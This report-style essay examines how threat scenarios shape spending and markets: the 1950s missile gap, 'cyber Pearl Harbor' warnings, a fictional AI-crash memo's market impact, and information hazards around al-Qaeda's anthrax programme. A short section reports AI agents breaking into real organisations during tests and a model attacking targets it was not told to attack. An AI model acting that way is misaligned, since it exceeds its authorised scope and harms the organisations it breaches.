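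This result is striking, but it is weak evidence about governments because the firms were spending their own money and had come to the event looking for ideas to fund. Nobody ran the same event without the story, so we don't know how much the story affected the funding. The quick funding also doesn't mean the ideas were bad, since a better way to protect supply chains could be useful even if no one ever hacks a refrigerator.

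### Why alarms pay

*The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) distinguishes threat inflation, or knowingly exaggerating a danger, from threat emphasis, in which a speaker sincerely thinks the danger is huge and appeals to fear to get something done. The two can sound exactly alike, and listeners usually can't tell what a speaker believes. A chapter on American defence politics from the Cato Institute uses "threat inflation" more broadly, for any speech that gives an exaggerated sense of danger. Its example is someone who warns a skier on a gentle slope in New Hampshire about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Every word may be true, but the warning omits how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

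A threat scenario with no stated probability can mislead in the same way, even when its author is honest. In this report, "threat inflation" means only knowing exaggeration.

The Cato Institute chapter explains alarms by who gains from them. A new weapons programme brings large benefits to a military service, its contractors and the districts where they work. All taxpayers share the cost, so few would save enough to make it worth studying foreign missiles and lobbying against the programme. Most of the information about the threat comes from the government or from analysts close to it. An agency therefore has good reason to stress dangers that suit its existing work, and it may stress them more as they fade, because its budget is then at risk.

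Officials are also under pressure to spend because, as Rosenberg points out, they are blamed more for spending too little on a threat than for spending too much. After an attack, people will ask why officials ignored the warnings, but hardly anyone will ask what else the money could have bought if no attack comes.

Yet the same theory predicts that governments will neglect some dangers. When a policy's benefits are spread thinly and its burdens fall on a few groups, those groups will resist and nobody will push back very hard. Agencies are also slow to take up threats that would force them to reorganise. An alarming story may correct this neglect by giving legislators a reason to act when no agency or industry would otherwise ask them to. So we can't tell whether an alarm has distorted a budget without knowing how much attention the danger was getting before.

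Rosenberg describes an alarm that had both good and bad results. In 1947, President Truman wanted money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism, but Americans had little interest in paying for it. His administration presented the problem as a worldwide communist threat and got the money, and later much more to rebuild Europe. But Truman's opponents asked why he wasn't doing more against the communists in China. To protect his European programme, he approved aid to the Chinese Nationalists in 1948, although he had warned that this would be "pouring money down a rat hole". State Department planners advised giving the minimum that would satisfy public opinion. The Nationalists lost the war the next year.

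The aid to China is unusually good evidence of misdirected money, because the officials who spent it thought even before the defeat that it would do little good. But the aid was also a political concession made to secure the European programme, so it would be unfair to judge the original alarm by the Chinese money alone.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States, a difference they called the missile gap. In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, with a rocket of the same type.

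A month later, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a secret report called *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age*, which became known as the Gaither report after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. Eisenhower had wanted advice on fallout shelters, but the panel had widened its inquiry to the whole nuclear balance. It warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to attack with ICBMs, and that American bombers would be almost defenceless on their bases. The panel recommended raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its full programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, roughly what the country then spent on its armed forces in one year. About half would have gone to shelters. The report's main conclusions soon leaked to the newspapers.

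The official forecasts were alarming too. In August 1958, a National Intelligence Estimate, which combines the judgements of the American intelligence agencies, concluded that the Soviet Union could have 100 ICBMs in service in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop predicted 1,000 Soviet ICBMs by 1961, compared with 70 American ones.

In September 1961, after American satellites photographed the likely missile sites, a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. Later accounts usually say that only about four were ready for use. The United States was ahead, with several dozen ICBMs by then, as well as missiles on submarines and a much larger fleet of long-range bombers.

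The 1958 forecast went wrong mainly because it described what Soviet factories could produce if they tried. Readers who took "could have 500" to mean "will have 500" confused a scenario with a forecast. Soviet leaders had decided to build very few of their first ICBMs, which were enormous, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, and to wait for a better missile. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made the mistake easier to make by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

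Eisenhower rejected most of the Gaither programme, including the shelters. American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found no sign of a large missile force, although they had not covered the whole country. The flights were secret, so he could not use the photographs to answer his critics. He still sped up several missile programmes and spread bombers across more bases, and in January 1958 he asked Congress for a little over $1 billion in extra funds.

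John F. Kennedy campaigned for the presidency in 1960 partly on the missile gap. In February 1961, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, and the White House quickly played down the remark. In March, Kennedy asked Congress for ten more submarines to carry Polaris missiles and for double the capacity to produce Minuteman missiles, new ICBMs that crews could launch quickly from underground silos. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 larger Titan II missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 Polaris missiles.

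#### Did the forecast cause the build-up?

McNamara later said that it had contributed. In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, he said the government knew in 1961 that the Soviet Union had few missiles but could build many more. He said the United States built a large force as insurance because it could not be sure what Soviet leaders intended, and would not have needed so many missiles if it had known more about their plans. This is the kind of evidence we should look for, because an official is citing the feared future as his reason for spending. But McNamara was also defending his own record, and uncertainty was a more respectable reason to give than politics.

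The timing counts against him, because the September 1961 estimate arrived before the government settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had wanted several thousand, while some of Kennedy's advisers thought about 600 would be enough. McNamara is said to have told the president that Congress would not accept many fewer than 1,000. If so, the final number was partly a compromise with the Air Force and its supporters, and an accurate forecast might not have changed it much.

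The intelligence agencies had also disagreed in ways that matched their interests. Air Force intelligence, whose service would operate the new ICBMs, generally gave the highest estimates of Soviet missiles, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. According to the Cato Institute chapter, rivalry between services can expose exaggeration because each fears losing money to the others. In this case, the Army and Navy recorded their doubts in secret documents, which could do little to calm the public.

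Some of the money was probably well spent. The Gaither panel was right that a surprise attack could destroy bombers crowded onto a few bases, and this was a serious problem even if the Soviets had fewer than 500 missiles. Submarines and underground silos made a surprise attack much less attractive. The United States would have built some of these weapons even if nobody had talked about a gap, since it had begun work on Polaris and its first ICBMs before Sputnik. The alarm most likely made the programmes faster and larger, and any waste was most likely in the last few hundred missiles.

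Rosenberg describes how Eisenhower and his allies in Congress also used the fear that followed Sputnik to pass the National Defense Education Act, a large programme of federal spending on education. Its supporters had various aims, and the Soviet threat gave them a common reason to vote for it. An assessment of the alarm should include this benefit as well as the cost of the surplus missiles.

#### The Soviet response

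In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, ended Khrushchev's bluff by announcing that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in the attack itself. The following year Khrushchev sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, from which they could reach much of the United States. Historians disagree about how much he did this to make up for his shortage of ICBMs and how much to protect Cuba from invasion.

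The Soviet Union had about 200 ICBMs in 1964 and about 1,500 by the early 1970s, when it had more than the United States. In his 1967 speech, McNamara said the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. If he was right, American fear of a missile gap helped create a real one about ten years later. But Soviet leaders had other reasons to build, including their humiliating retreat from Cuba and pressure from the armed forces and weapons industry. A smaller American force might have led to a smaller Soviet one, but some Soviet build-up was likely in any case.

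### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

Warnings about a "cyber Pearl Harbor" are harder to check than claims about the missile gap, because missiles can be counted. These warnings describe a sudden attack through computer networks that cuts off power, water, transport or banking and throws a country into chaos. *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (Lawson, 2011) collects many of them. In 1994, the futurist Alvin Toffler warned that foreign enemies could shut down the American banking system from abroad. In a 2010 book, Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagined an attack that destroyed or disrupted all of America's infrastructure in 15 minutes and killed thousands of people.

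Sean Lawson, a communication scholar at the University of Utah, accepted for the sake of argument that hackers could knock out vital systems, and asked whether society would then collapse. In the 1920s, advocates of air power made much the same prediction about bombing. They thought modern countries depended so heavily on connected industries, railways and communications that a sudden air attack would paralyse them. The quick victories they expected didn't come, and Lawson concluded that societies are tougher than such stories assume.

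He also thought the stories had worked. By 2011 the United States had a White House cybersecurity coordinator, a military Cyber Command and several cybersecurity bills before Congress. But real attacks had occurred in the same years, including large ones on Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008, and Google had accused China of hacking it in 2010. The new offices might have been created without the stories. We also can't infer what an office's staff work on from its creation, since people who defend networks against sabotage will usually stop some thieves and spies too.

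#### Did doom distract from ordinary attacks?

A more serious criticism is that these scenarios made officials prepare for the wrong attack. In C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), Lawson and Michael Middleton argue that 25 years of worry about attacks on infrastructure left Americans focused on the wrong threat when Russia used stolen emails and propaganda to interfere in the 2016 presidential election. They quote James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), who compared the defence of infrastructure to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940. Their longer study, *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, traces the Pearl Harbor comparison from 1991 to 2016 and finds that government officials were mainly responsible for spreading it, often without evidence or a clear idea of who would attack.

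Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) similarly argues that talk of catastrophe in Britain distracts from ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), espionage and ordinary crime. It adds that many organisations still lack basic protection.

Both articles may be right about attention, but neither gives spending figures. To show that money went to the wrong place, we would need to know how much governments spent on protecting infrastructure, how much they spent on other kinds of security, and how the shares changed after prominent warnings. Even those figures would be hard to interpret, because updating software and training staff help against almost every kind of attack. Officials may also have been slow to respond in 2016 for other reasons, such as a fear of appearing to take sides in an election. The government responded to the attack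 by adding election systems to its official list of critical infrastructure, which suggests the existing effort was of some use.

The figures for losses are better. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) found 24 cyber attacks since 1998 that each hit many victims and caused at least $800 million in damage, measured in 2025 dollars. One of the best known is NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017 and did about $10 billion of damage. In 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, about 350 times the damage from NotPetya.

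This comparison gives us reason to question the larger figure but doesn't prove that figure wrong, because a future attack could be worse than any so far. The estimates of past damage are also rough. Many come from popular articles that list famous computer viruses, and for ten of the 24 attacks Johansmeyer found only one figure, or several identical ones. He also left out attacks on a single victim, however expensive. His list still shows that costly attacks are fairly common, at almost one a year, and that none has come close to the Lloyd's scenario.

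#### What changed in 2026

Most of this criticism came before AI systems broke into real organisations in 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the research group METR, examined one case in which about 700 AI agents from the company OpenAI joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking skills. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reported that badly configured tests had let models made by another company, Anthropic, get into three real organisations.

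AI systems have also carried out long attacks in simulations. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that an OpenAI model attacked targets it had not been told to attack, through software they relied on. It succeeded in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The testers had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such behaviour.

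These events weaken any argument that a disastrous attack is unlikely because none has happened yet. Past attacks depended on a limited supply of skilled people, and AI systems may remove that limit. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, an earlier CSIS article, argued that warning of imminent catastrophe might have been reasonable two decades before but no longer was, a judgement that now needs new support.

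Other parts of the criticism still hold. None of the incidents shut down a country's power or banking, so they don't refute Lawson's claim that society would cope with such a shutdown. They also looked more like ordinary break-ins than like Pearl Harbor, which strengthens the case for the basic protection that Chatham House recommended. Attacks in 2026 can't show how well governments spent their budgets in 2010, or whether earlier warnings took money from better uses.

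### What would prove that money was misdirected?

The absence of an attack proves very little. What counts is the opportunity cost, judged on the evidence available when officials made the choice.

Suppose that a government has $40 million to spend on computer security for one year. It could protect the power grid against an attack that would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening that year. If the protection halves that chance, its expected benefit is

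0.5 × 0.01 × $10 billion = $50 million.

Or the government could help hospitals and small firms protect themselves against ransomware, which costs them $2 billion a year. If this prevents 5% of the losses, its expected benefit is

0.05 × $2 billion = $100 million.

Protecting the grid is worth more than it costs, so an auditor who looked only at that project would approve it. But choosing it means giving up a benefit of $100 million to get one of $50 million. If a frightening scenario led to that choice, it misdirected the money, even if the attack came that year and the officials who had protected the grid looked wise.

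The answer depends heavily on the probability of an attack. At 2% the two options are equally good, and at 3% protecting the grid is clearly better. A government might also reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster from which the country would struggle to recover. So anyone who says a scenario wasted money needs to estimate the odds, just as the scenario's writer does. They also need budget records showing what the money would otherwise have paid for, and some evidence that the scenario caused the change in spending.

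## Can a fictional scenario move financial markets?

On Sunday, 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small American investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written with Alap Shah. The memo is dated 30 June 2028 and looks back on an imaginary crash caused by AI working too well. On Monday the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, fell 1%, and shares in several companies named in the memo fell much further. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused" by self-published fiction.

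"What follows is a scenario, not a prediction," the authors wrote near the top. They hoped to prepare readers for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely outcomes with very large losses. The opening gave no probability. When asked about it afterwards, they said only that they could not put the chance at zero, according to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*. Someone could agree with that whether they thought the chance was one in ten thousand or one in three.

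### How the imaginary crisis unfolds

The story starts with a real event, the improvement of AI coding tools in late 2025. Companies realise they could build the software they now rent, and they use this to demand discounts. The software firms lose revenue, lay off staff and spend some of the savings on AI. Their customers are laying off staff too, and since many software firms charge per user, a customer that cuts 15% of its workforce also cancels 15% of its licences.

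In most recessions, falling sales would soon make companies spend less on new technology. That doesn't happen in this scenario, because spending on AI replaces some of the spending on employees. In one example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled, although its total spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

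Meanwhile, consumers let AI agents do their shopping. The agents don't favor familiar apps, so they compare the delivery company DoorDash with all its rivals and choose the cheapest. They also avoid the 2–3% fee on card payments by paying in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value. Mastercard's growth slows, and American Express suffers most because it also loses its well-paid customers.

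According to the scenario, the top 10% of American earners account for more than half of all consumer spending, so losing 2% of white-collar jobs cuts spending on non-essentials by 3–4%. A product manager who earned $180,000 now makes $45,000 driving for Uber, and competition from people like her pushes down other drivers' pay. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters, but by the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession.

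The recession then spreads to finance through private credit, which is lending by investment firms rather than banks. These firms had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. In September 2027 the software company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan. Life insurers hold many similar loans, and when regulators make them keep more capital against possible losses, they have to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. Share prices crash that November.

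In the scenario, by June 2028 banks are wondering whether professionals with excellent credit records can keep paying their mortgages. Unemployment is 10.2%, and house prices in San Francisco have fallen 11% in a year. The S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak of nearly 8,000, to about 5,000.

### What happened to share prices

Investors had other news to react to besides the memo. On Friday the Supreme Court ruled against most of President Trump's tariffs, and he announced a temporary 10% tariff to replace them. On Saturday he raised it to 15%, as CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026) reported. Investors also worried about a possible war with Iran. On Monday Anthropic announced a tool for modernising programs written in COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still use. IBM, which earns money from COBOL systems, had its worst trading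 day since 2000, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*.

The table gives Monday's closing figures from *Stock Market Update*, KQ2 and Trading Economics' *Wall Street Slumps on AI Angst and Tariff Turmoil* (2026).

| Company | Change on 23 February | Named in the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| KKR (private equity and credit) | −8.9% | Yes |
| Capital One (credit cards) | −8.8% | Yes |
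| American Express | −7.2% | Yes |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | Yes |
| Mastercard | −5.8% | Yes |
| Visa | −4.5% | Yes |
| Blue Owl (private credit) | −3.4% | Yes |
| IBM | −13.1% | No |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | −9.9% | No |

Shares in the seven named companies fell by about 6.5% on average. Reporters tend to list the shares that fell furthest, so the average fall across all the companies in the memo may have been smaller.

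On Tuesday the S&P 500 rose 0.8% and recovered about three-quarters of Monday's loss. Rennison (2026) reported in *Bleak research report stokes AI debate on Wall Street* that the travel company Expedia rose 5% after falling 7%, while IBM regained only 3%. That left IBM about 10% below Friday's price.

War with Iran began on 28 February, and any effect of the memo on the indices after that date is very hard to detect. According to Citrini Research, the indices came close to a correction, usually defined as a 10% fall from a peak, and then reached record highs after a ceasefire in early April. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted an analyst who attributed the extreme price moves since April to "AI excitement". The record highs show that Monday's fall didn't start a long decline in the market, but they don't refute the memo, because in its scenario shares keep rising until October.

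#### The sell-off before the memo

For weeks, investors had been selling shares in companies that AI might hurt. In early February, Anthropic released tools for legal, financial, sales and marketing work, and an index of about 1,000 large American companies fell 2.5% in three days, according to Interactive Brokers. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) reports that shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell information to lawyers and other professionals, also fell.

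The S&P 500 lost 1.6% on 12 February, more than it lost on the day after the memo. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, attributed the 12 February fall to the same fear of AI. The memo mentions a "Q1 2026 software crash", so the earlier sell-off evidently helped inspire the story.

### Did investors learn something?

The economist Paul Krugman thought investors had nothing to learn from the memo because, as he pointed out in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, it contained opinions but no new facts. But an argument can be useful without new facts. Many investors who knew about AI shopping agents may never have considered how those agents would affect card fees, just as some of Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters may not have thought of Poland.

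The card companies' share prices give this explanation some support. In the memo, American Express does worst, and Visa recovers some of its losses because it is better prepared for stablecoins. On Monday, American Express fell the most of the three card networks, followed by Mastercard and then Visa. This could be a coincidence, because American Express also lends to its cardholders and its shares often fall further than Visa's when investors worry about the economy.

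The timing is harder to explain. The memo had circulated since Sunday, so investors who had read it and lowered their valuations should have sold when the market opened. But *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) notes that the S&P 500 opened almost unchanged and briefly rose before software shares fell and the selling spread to financial companies. Some investors may have heard of the memo only that morning, and a flat index can hide early falls in particular shares. Still, the delay suggests that many investors were waiting for something before selling.

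### Did the memo give investors a signal to sell?

They may have been waiting for each other. Suppose that a fund manager can sell a share today for $97. She thinks it will be worth $100 next week if other investors keep their shares and $90 if many of them sell. If the probability that many of them sell is p, the average value of keeping the share is

$100 − ($10 × p).

This is less than $97 when p is above 30%. Now suppose everyone in her business is reading the same gloomy memo, and she raises p from 20% to 40%. Keeping the share is now worth $96 on average, so she sells, although her opinion of the company's profits hasn't changed. She can have this reason to sell without believing the memo, as long as she expects other people to act on it or to think that others will.

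This is close to what happens in Merton's bank run. One difference is that a bank can fail because its customers withdraw their money, while most companies can survive a low share price. Another is that investors who don't need to sell soon can ignore the episode.

A story can coordinate investors in this way only if they know that many others have seen it. In *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Linas put the memo's readership on the social network X at 16 million and noted that Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before 2008, had shared it. James van Geelen, Citrini's founder, gave much the same explanation. PYMNTS quotes him as saying the article "served as a focus point" for investors already worried about AI.

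The market reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model is a partial precedent. The Chinese company released the model on 20 January 2025, but share prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after other people's analyses had circulated. Data on how many people were using the model also came out in those days, however, so investors were learning new facts as well. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares this with the release of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, to which markets reacted almost at once, so investors evidently don't always need a few days of commentary before they sell.

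If the memo worked mainly as a signal, we would expect selling to start slowly and then build, and prices to recover once the selling stopped. The S&P 500 followed this pattern, although an index often recovers from a 1% fall for no particular reason.

### Was the memo just a convenient explanation?

Journalists have to explain the market every day, and a viral story about economic collapse is more interesting than tariffs. Linas wrote that the memo "moved the Dow 821 points". The Dow Jones Industrial Average is an index of 30 large companies, and a $1 change in any of their share prices moves it by about six points. IBM fell $33.78, which accounts for roughly 200 of the 822 points, but the obvious cause was the COBOL tool. Even American Express, which fell $24.94, accounts for only about 150.

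FXStreet's *The Citrini report* argues that too many investors had put their money into AI and were ready to sell at the first credible bad story. If so, another gloomy article or disappointing results might have had the same effect a few days later. A Wall Street trading desk quoted by Rennison thought Monday's selling resembled the selling it had seen for months.

These other causes explain the fall in the whole market better than they explain which shares fell most. New tariffs don't give investors much reason to sell American Express rather than a furniture importer. Private credit firms had a separate problem, because Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals from one of its funds the week before. But Blue Owl itself fell much less than KKR on Monday.

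#### What an event study could show

Economists often try to isolate the effect of news with an event study, which compares a share's actual return with the return they would have expected on an ordinary day. Suppose that American Express usually moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. The market fell 1.04% on Monday, so the part of the fall that needs explaining is

−7.2% − (1.2 × −1.04%) ≈ −6.0%.

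The calculation doesn't show how much of the 6% was due to the memo, because the figure would also include the effect of anything else that hit card companies that day. Comparing American Express with its rivals wouldn't help much, since the memo was about them too. Brattle warns that AI news often spills over in this way and distorts event studies.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) includes the press coverage of 23 February in its calendar of AI news but gives no separate result for that day, because the date overlaps with its next event on 24 February. A better test would use minute-by-minute prices from Monday to compare every company in the memo, including the imagined winners, with similar companies it didn't mention, and check whether their prices diverged before or after the COBOL announcement.

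On present evidence, the memo probably added to Monday's losses among card and delivery companies, and perhaps private credit firms, mostly by giving nervous investors a shared reason to sell. It probably accounts for much less of the fall in the overall market.

### Could the crisis really happen?

Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply the same week. He noted that job advertisements for software engineers were 11% higher than a year earlier and that daily use of AI at work was stable (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). This is good evidence that the crisis had not begun in February 2026. But the memo dated the collapse in advertisements to November and December, so Flight's figures don't show whether it was wrong.

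His argument about cost is stronger. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies use now, which would make computing more expensive. Once a task costs more to do with AI than with a person, companies will stop replacing people. The authors assume that AI keeps getting cheaper, so the disagreement is over whether the supply of chips and electricity can grow as fast as demand.

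Flight and Krugman both argued that higher productivity lowers prices and leaves people with more to spend on other things. Flight added that the scenario works only if wages collapse completely and the owners of capital spend none of their profits. That condition is too strict, because demand can fall even when owners spend most of their gains. If $100 billion a year moves from workers, who would have spent $90 billion of it, to owners, who spend or invest only $60 billion, demand falls by $30 billion. Lower prices, tax cuts or lower interest rates could offset that drop, and PYMNTS noted that the memo contains little about how governments would respond.

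Krugman allowed that AI could cause a recession in one case, if the people and companies that lost from it were deep in debt and had to cut their spending sharply, but he saw no evidence of this. The second half of the memo is an attempt to describe such a case, with indebted software companies and professionals with large mortgages. Critics who want to show that the scenario is impossible therefore need to look at these debts and who holds them.

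The authors also claim that their feedback loop has "no natural brake". A loop can do damage and still come to an end. If every 100 lost jobs lead to 50 more through lower spending, and those 50 lead to 25, the total is

100 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 200.

If every 100 lost jobs lead to 90 more, an initial loss of 100 jobs grows to a total of 1,000. Losses continue without limit only if each round eliminates at least as many jobs as the last. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) presents a more detailed model with a similar threshold, which depends on how quickly the economy creates new work for people. The memo's authors thought AI would do most of the new work too, but they didn't estimate how close the economy was to the threshold.

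A milder version of the scenario is easier to defend. Lichtenberg describes the "Engels' pause", a period in early industrial Britain when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Something similar could happen again without a crash in shares or mortgages. Jim Reid, a strategist at Deutsche Bank, complained that the memo relied on narrative and emotion, but added that this "doesn't mean it will ultimately be wrong".

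Shah said the purpose was to prevent the events in the memo, so he was hoping for a self-defeating prophecy. Van Geelen said he had not expected share prices to move and would not have made the article free if he had.

### Did the authors stand to gain?

Citrini had money at stake in the future it described. Citrini Research says it has held investments since 2023 that gain when companies in the supply chain for electrical power equipment do well. In the memo, companies that supply AI data centres prosper even as the rest of the economy sinks. Fortune (2026) reported van Geelen's claim that his portfolio had gained more than 200% since May 2023.

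None of this shows that either author profited from Monday's fall. To do so, they would have had to bet against the falling shares, for example by borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back at a lower price. Both men's trading records would show whether they did, and readers can judge more easily when authors list their holdings. Citrini could also gain without such a bet, because it sells research and the memo made it famous.

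### What harm does a brief fall do?

PYMNTS put the sell-off at about $300 billion. That figure measures the fall in the shares' market value, not a loss of factories or software. Someone who sold one American Express share at Monday's closing price got $24.94 less than they would have on Friday. If the price later recovered, the buyer gained what the seller had given up, and shareholders who kept their shares lost nothing. If the shares had been overpriced, the fall was a useful correction.

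Some people can't wait for prices to recover. An investor who bought shares with borrowed money may have to sell when they fall, and a retired person may need the cash that week. Companies that need to raise money while prices are low can suffer too. A company whose shares have fallen 8.9%, as KKR's did, must issue almost 10% more shares to raise the same amount. If lenders also become nervous, a sound software company may pay more for a loan or fail to get one, and then cancel a project that would have made money.

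We can't tell from share prices whether the memo changed any decision of this kind. Better evidence would be a lender's records that cite the memo as a reason for refusing a loan, or a company's explanation of why it postponed a share sale that week. Blue Owl's restriction on withdrawals doesn't count, since it came before the memo.

In the scenario, software companies' shares fall by 40–60%, directors demand action, and managers respond by laying off staff and buying more AI. If a scenario frightened investors enough to cause a fall that large, it could help bring about the layoffs it described. A 1% fall that mostly reversed the next day would put very little pressure on directors to act, though directors at a company like IBM, whose shares were still down by about 10%, might feel more.

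## Can describing or preparing for a threat create new dangers?

A warning about a weapon may cause harm if it reaches just one hostile reader, while a gloomy memo about the economy does little harm unless many investors act on it. Preparing for a threat can also cause accidents or alarm a rival. Some AI researchers think that stories about dangerous AI may affect how AI systems behave. The evidence is much stronger for some of these dangers than for others.

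### The al-Qaeda memo

In late 2001, Alan Cullison, a Wall Street Journal reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two used computers for $1,100 to replace a broken laptop. According to his account, quoted in ArtsJournal (2004), someone had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul on 12 November, the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the main user of one of them.

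The files included a message about chemical and biological weapons that al-Zawahiri sent on 15 April 1999 to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program* prints part of it. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading a book on the subject, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed such weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning that they were easy to make from ordinary supplies. He thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against, and he wanted to find a specialist.

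He and Atif started a programme the next month on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. They recruited Abdur Rauf, a Pakistani microbiologist, who looked for supplies in Europe but reported that he could not obtain a harmful strain of anthrax. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree, continued the work at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led invasion in October 2001. Malaysian police arrested him that December, and al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack.

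#### Did American warnings start the programme?

Al-Zawahiri didn't say in the message whose warnings he had heard. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests they came from William Cohen, then the US defense secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. A photograph of Cohen with the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan, but this would show only that someone there had seen it.

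George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time, instead attributed al-Qaeda's interest to Aum Shinrikyo's nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Bin Laden had declared in 1998, before al-Zawahiri's message, that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* adds that al-Qaeda may have wanted a deterrent, or may have turned to other weapons because its nuclear programme had stalled.

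Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the US government's investigation of al-Qaeda's weapons after 2001, argues in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that the group's leaders chose weapons for the damage they would do, not because they were easy to get. As evidence, he notes that al-Zawahiri cancelled an attack on the New York subway with a crude cyanide device because he wanted "something better". If Mowatt-Larssen is right, hearing that biological weapons were easy to make would not have been enough to interest al-Qaeda, but Cohen had also told his audience how many people these weapons could kill.

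These explanations are compatible. Bin Laden may have wanted any weapon that could kill on a large scale, and American warnings may have helped his deputy, al-Zawahiri, choose one. The message is unusually good evidence of the warnings' influence because al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to lie about where he got the idea. He could still have been mistaken, and without the warnings he might have found the idea elsewhere later.

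There is much less evidence that the warnings made anyone less safe. The programme they may have inspired was small and failed to produce a weapon in the two and a half years before the invasion, though it might have succeeded with more time. A US commission concluded in 2005 that intelligence agencies had underestimated its progress during the same years that officials were giving the public exaggerated warnings.

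### When is it dangerous to draw attention to a threat?

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguishes several ways true information can do harm. Specific data, such as a blueprint for a bomb, can be dangerous, and a general idea can be too if a capable reader can work out the details. Drawing attention to something that is already public also carries a risk, which Bostrom calls an "attention hazard".

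The al-Qaeda case is mainly an example of this last risk. Scientists and historians had been publishing work on biological weapons for decades, and al-Zawahiri could have read it at any time. But an attacker has many methods to choose from, and he can learn from a warning which ones his enemies fear most. As defenders get better at identifying their worst weaknesses, their public statements become more useful to him.

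Bostrom's definition covers only true information, so it excludes Cohen's greatly exaggerated claim about the sugar bag. Exaggeration can make a weapon more attractive, but it can also lead an enemy to waste time on something he can't do. Within months of starting, al-Zawahiri was complaining of wasted effort and money. Exaggerating in the hope of this result would still be reckless, because a group that fails at first may find better scientists.

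Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the danger of publishing a weakness depends on who the potential attackers are. Publishing mostly helps defenders if the attackers are few and highly skilled, because they probably know about the weakness already. But if there are many unskilled attackers, even an obvious idea may be risky to publish, because many of them would not have thought of it themselves.

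Lewis and colleagues also give an older and more serious example than al-Qaeda, the 1925 Geneva Protocol, in which governments renounced the use of biological weapons. They say Japan concluded from this that Western powers considered such weapons useful, and was inspired to develop its own. Japan's interest did lead to deaths, because it used the weapons in the Second World War. But Japan had scientists who could have thought of these weapons without the treaty, and the treaty may also have restrained other countries.

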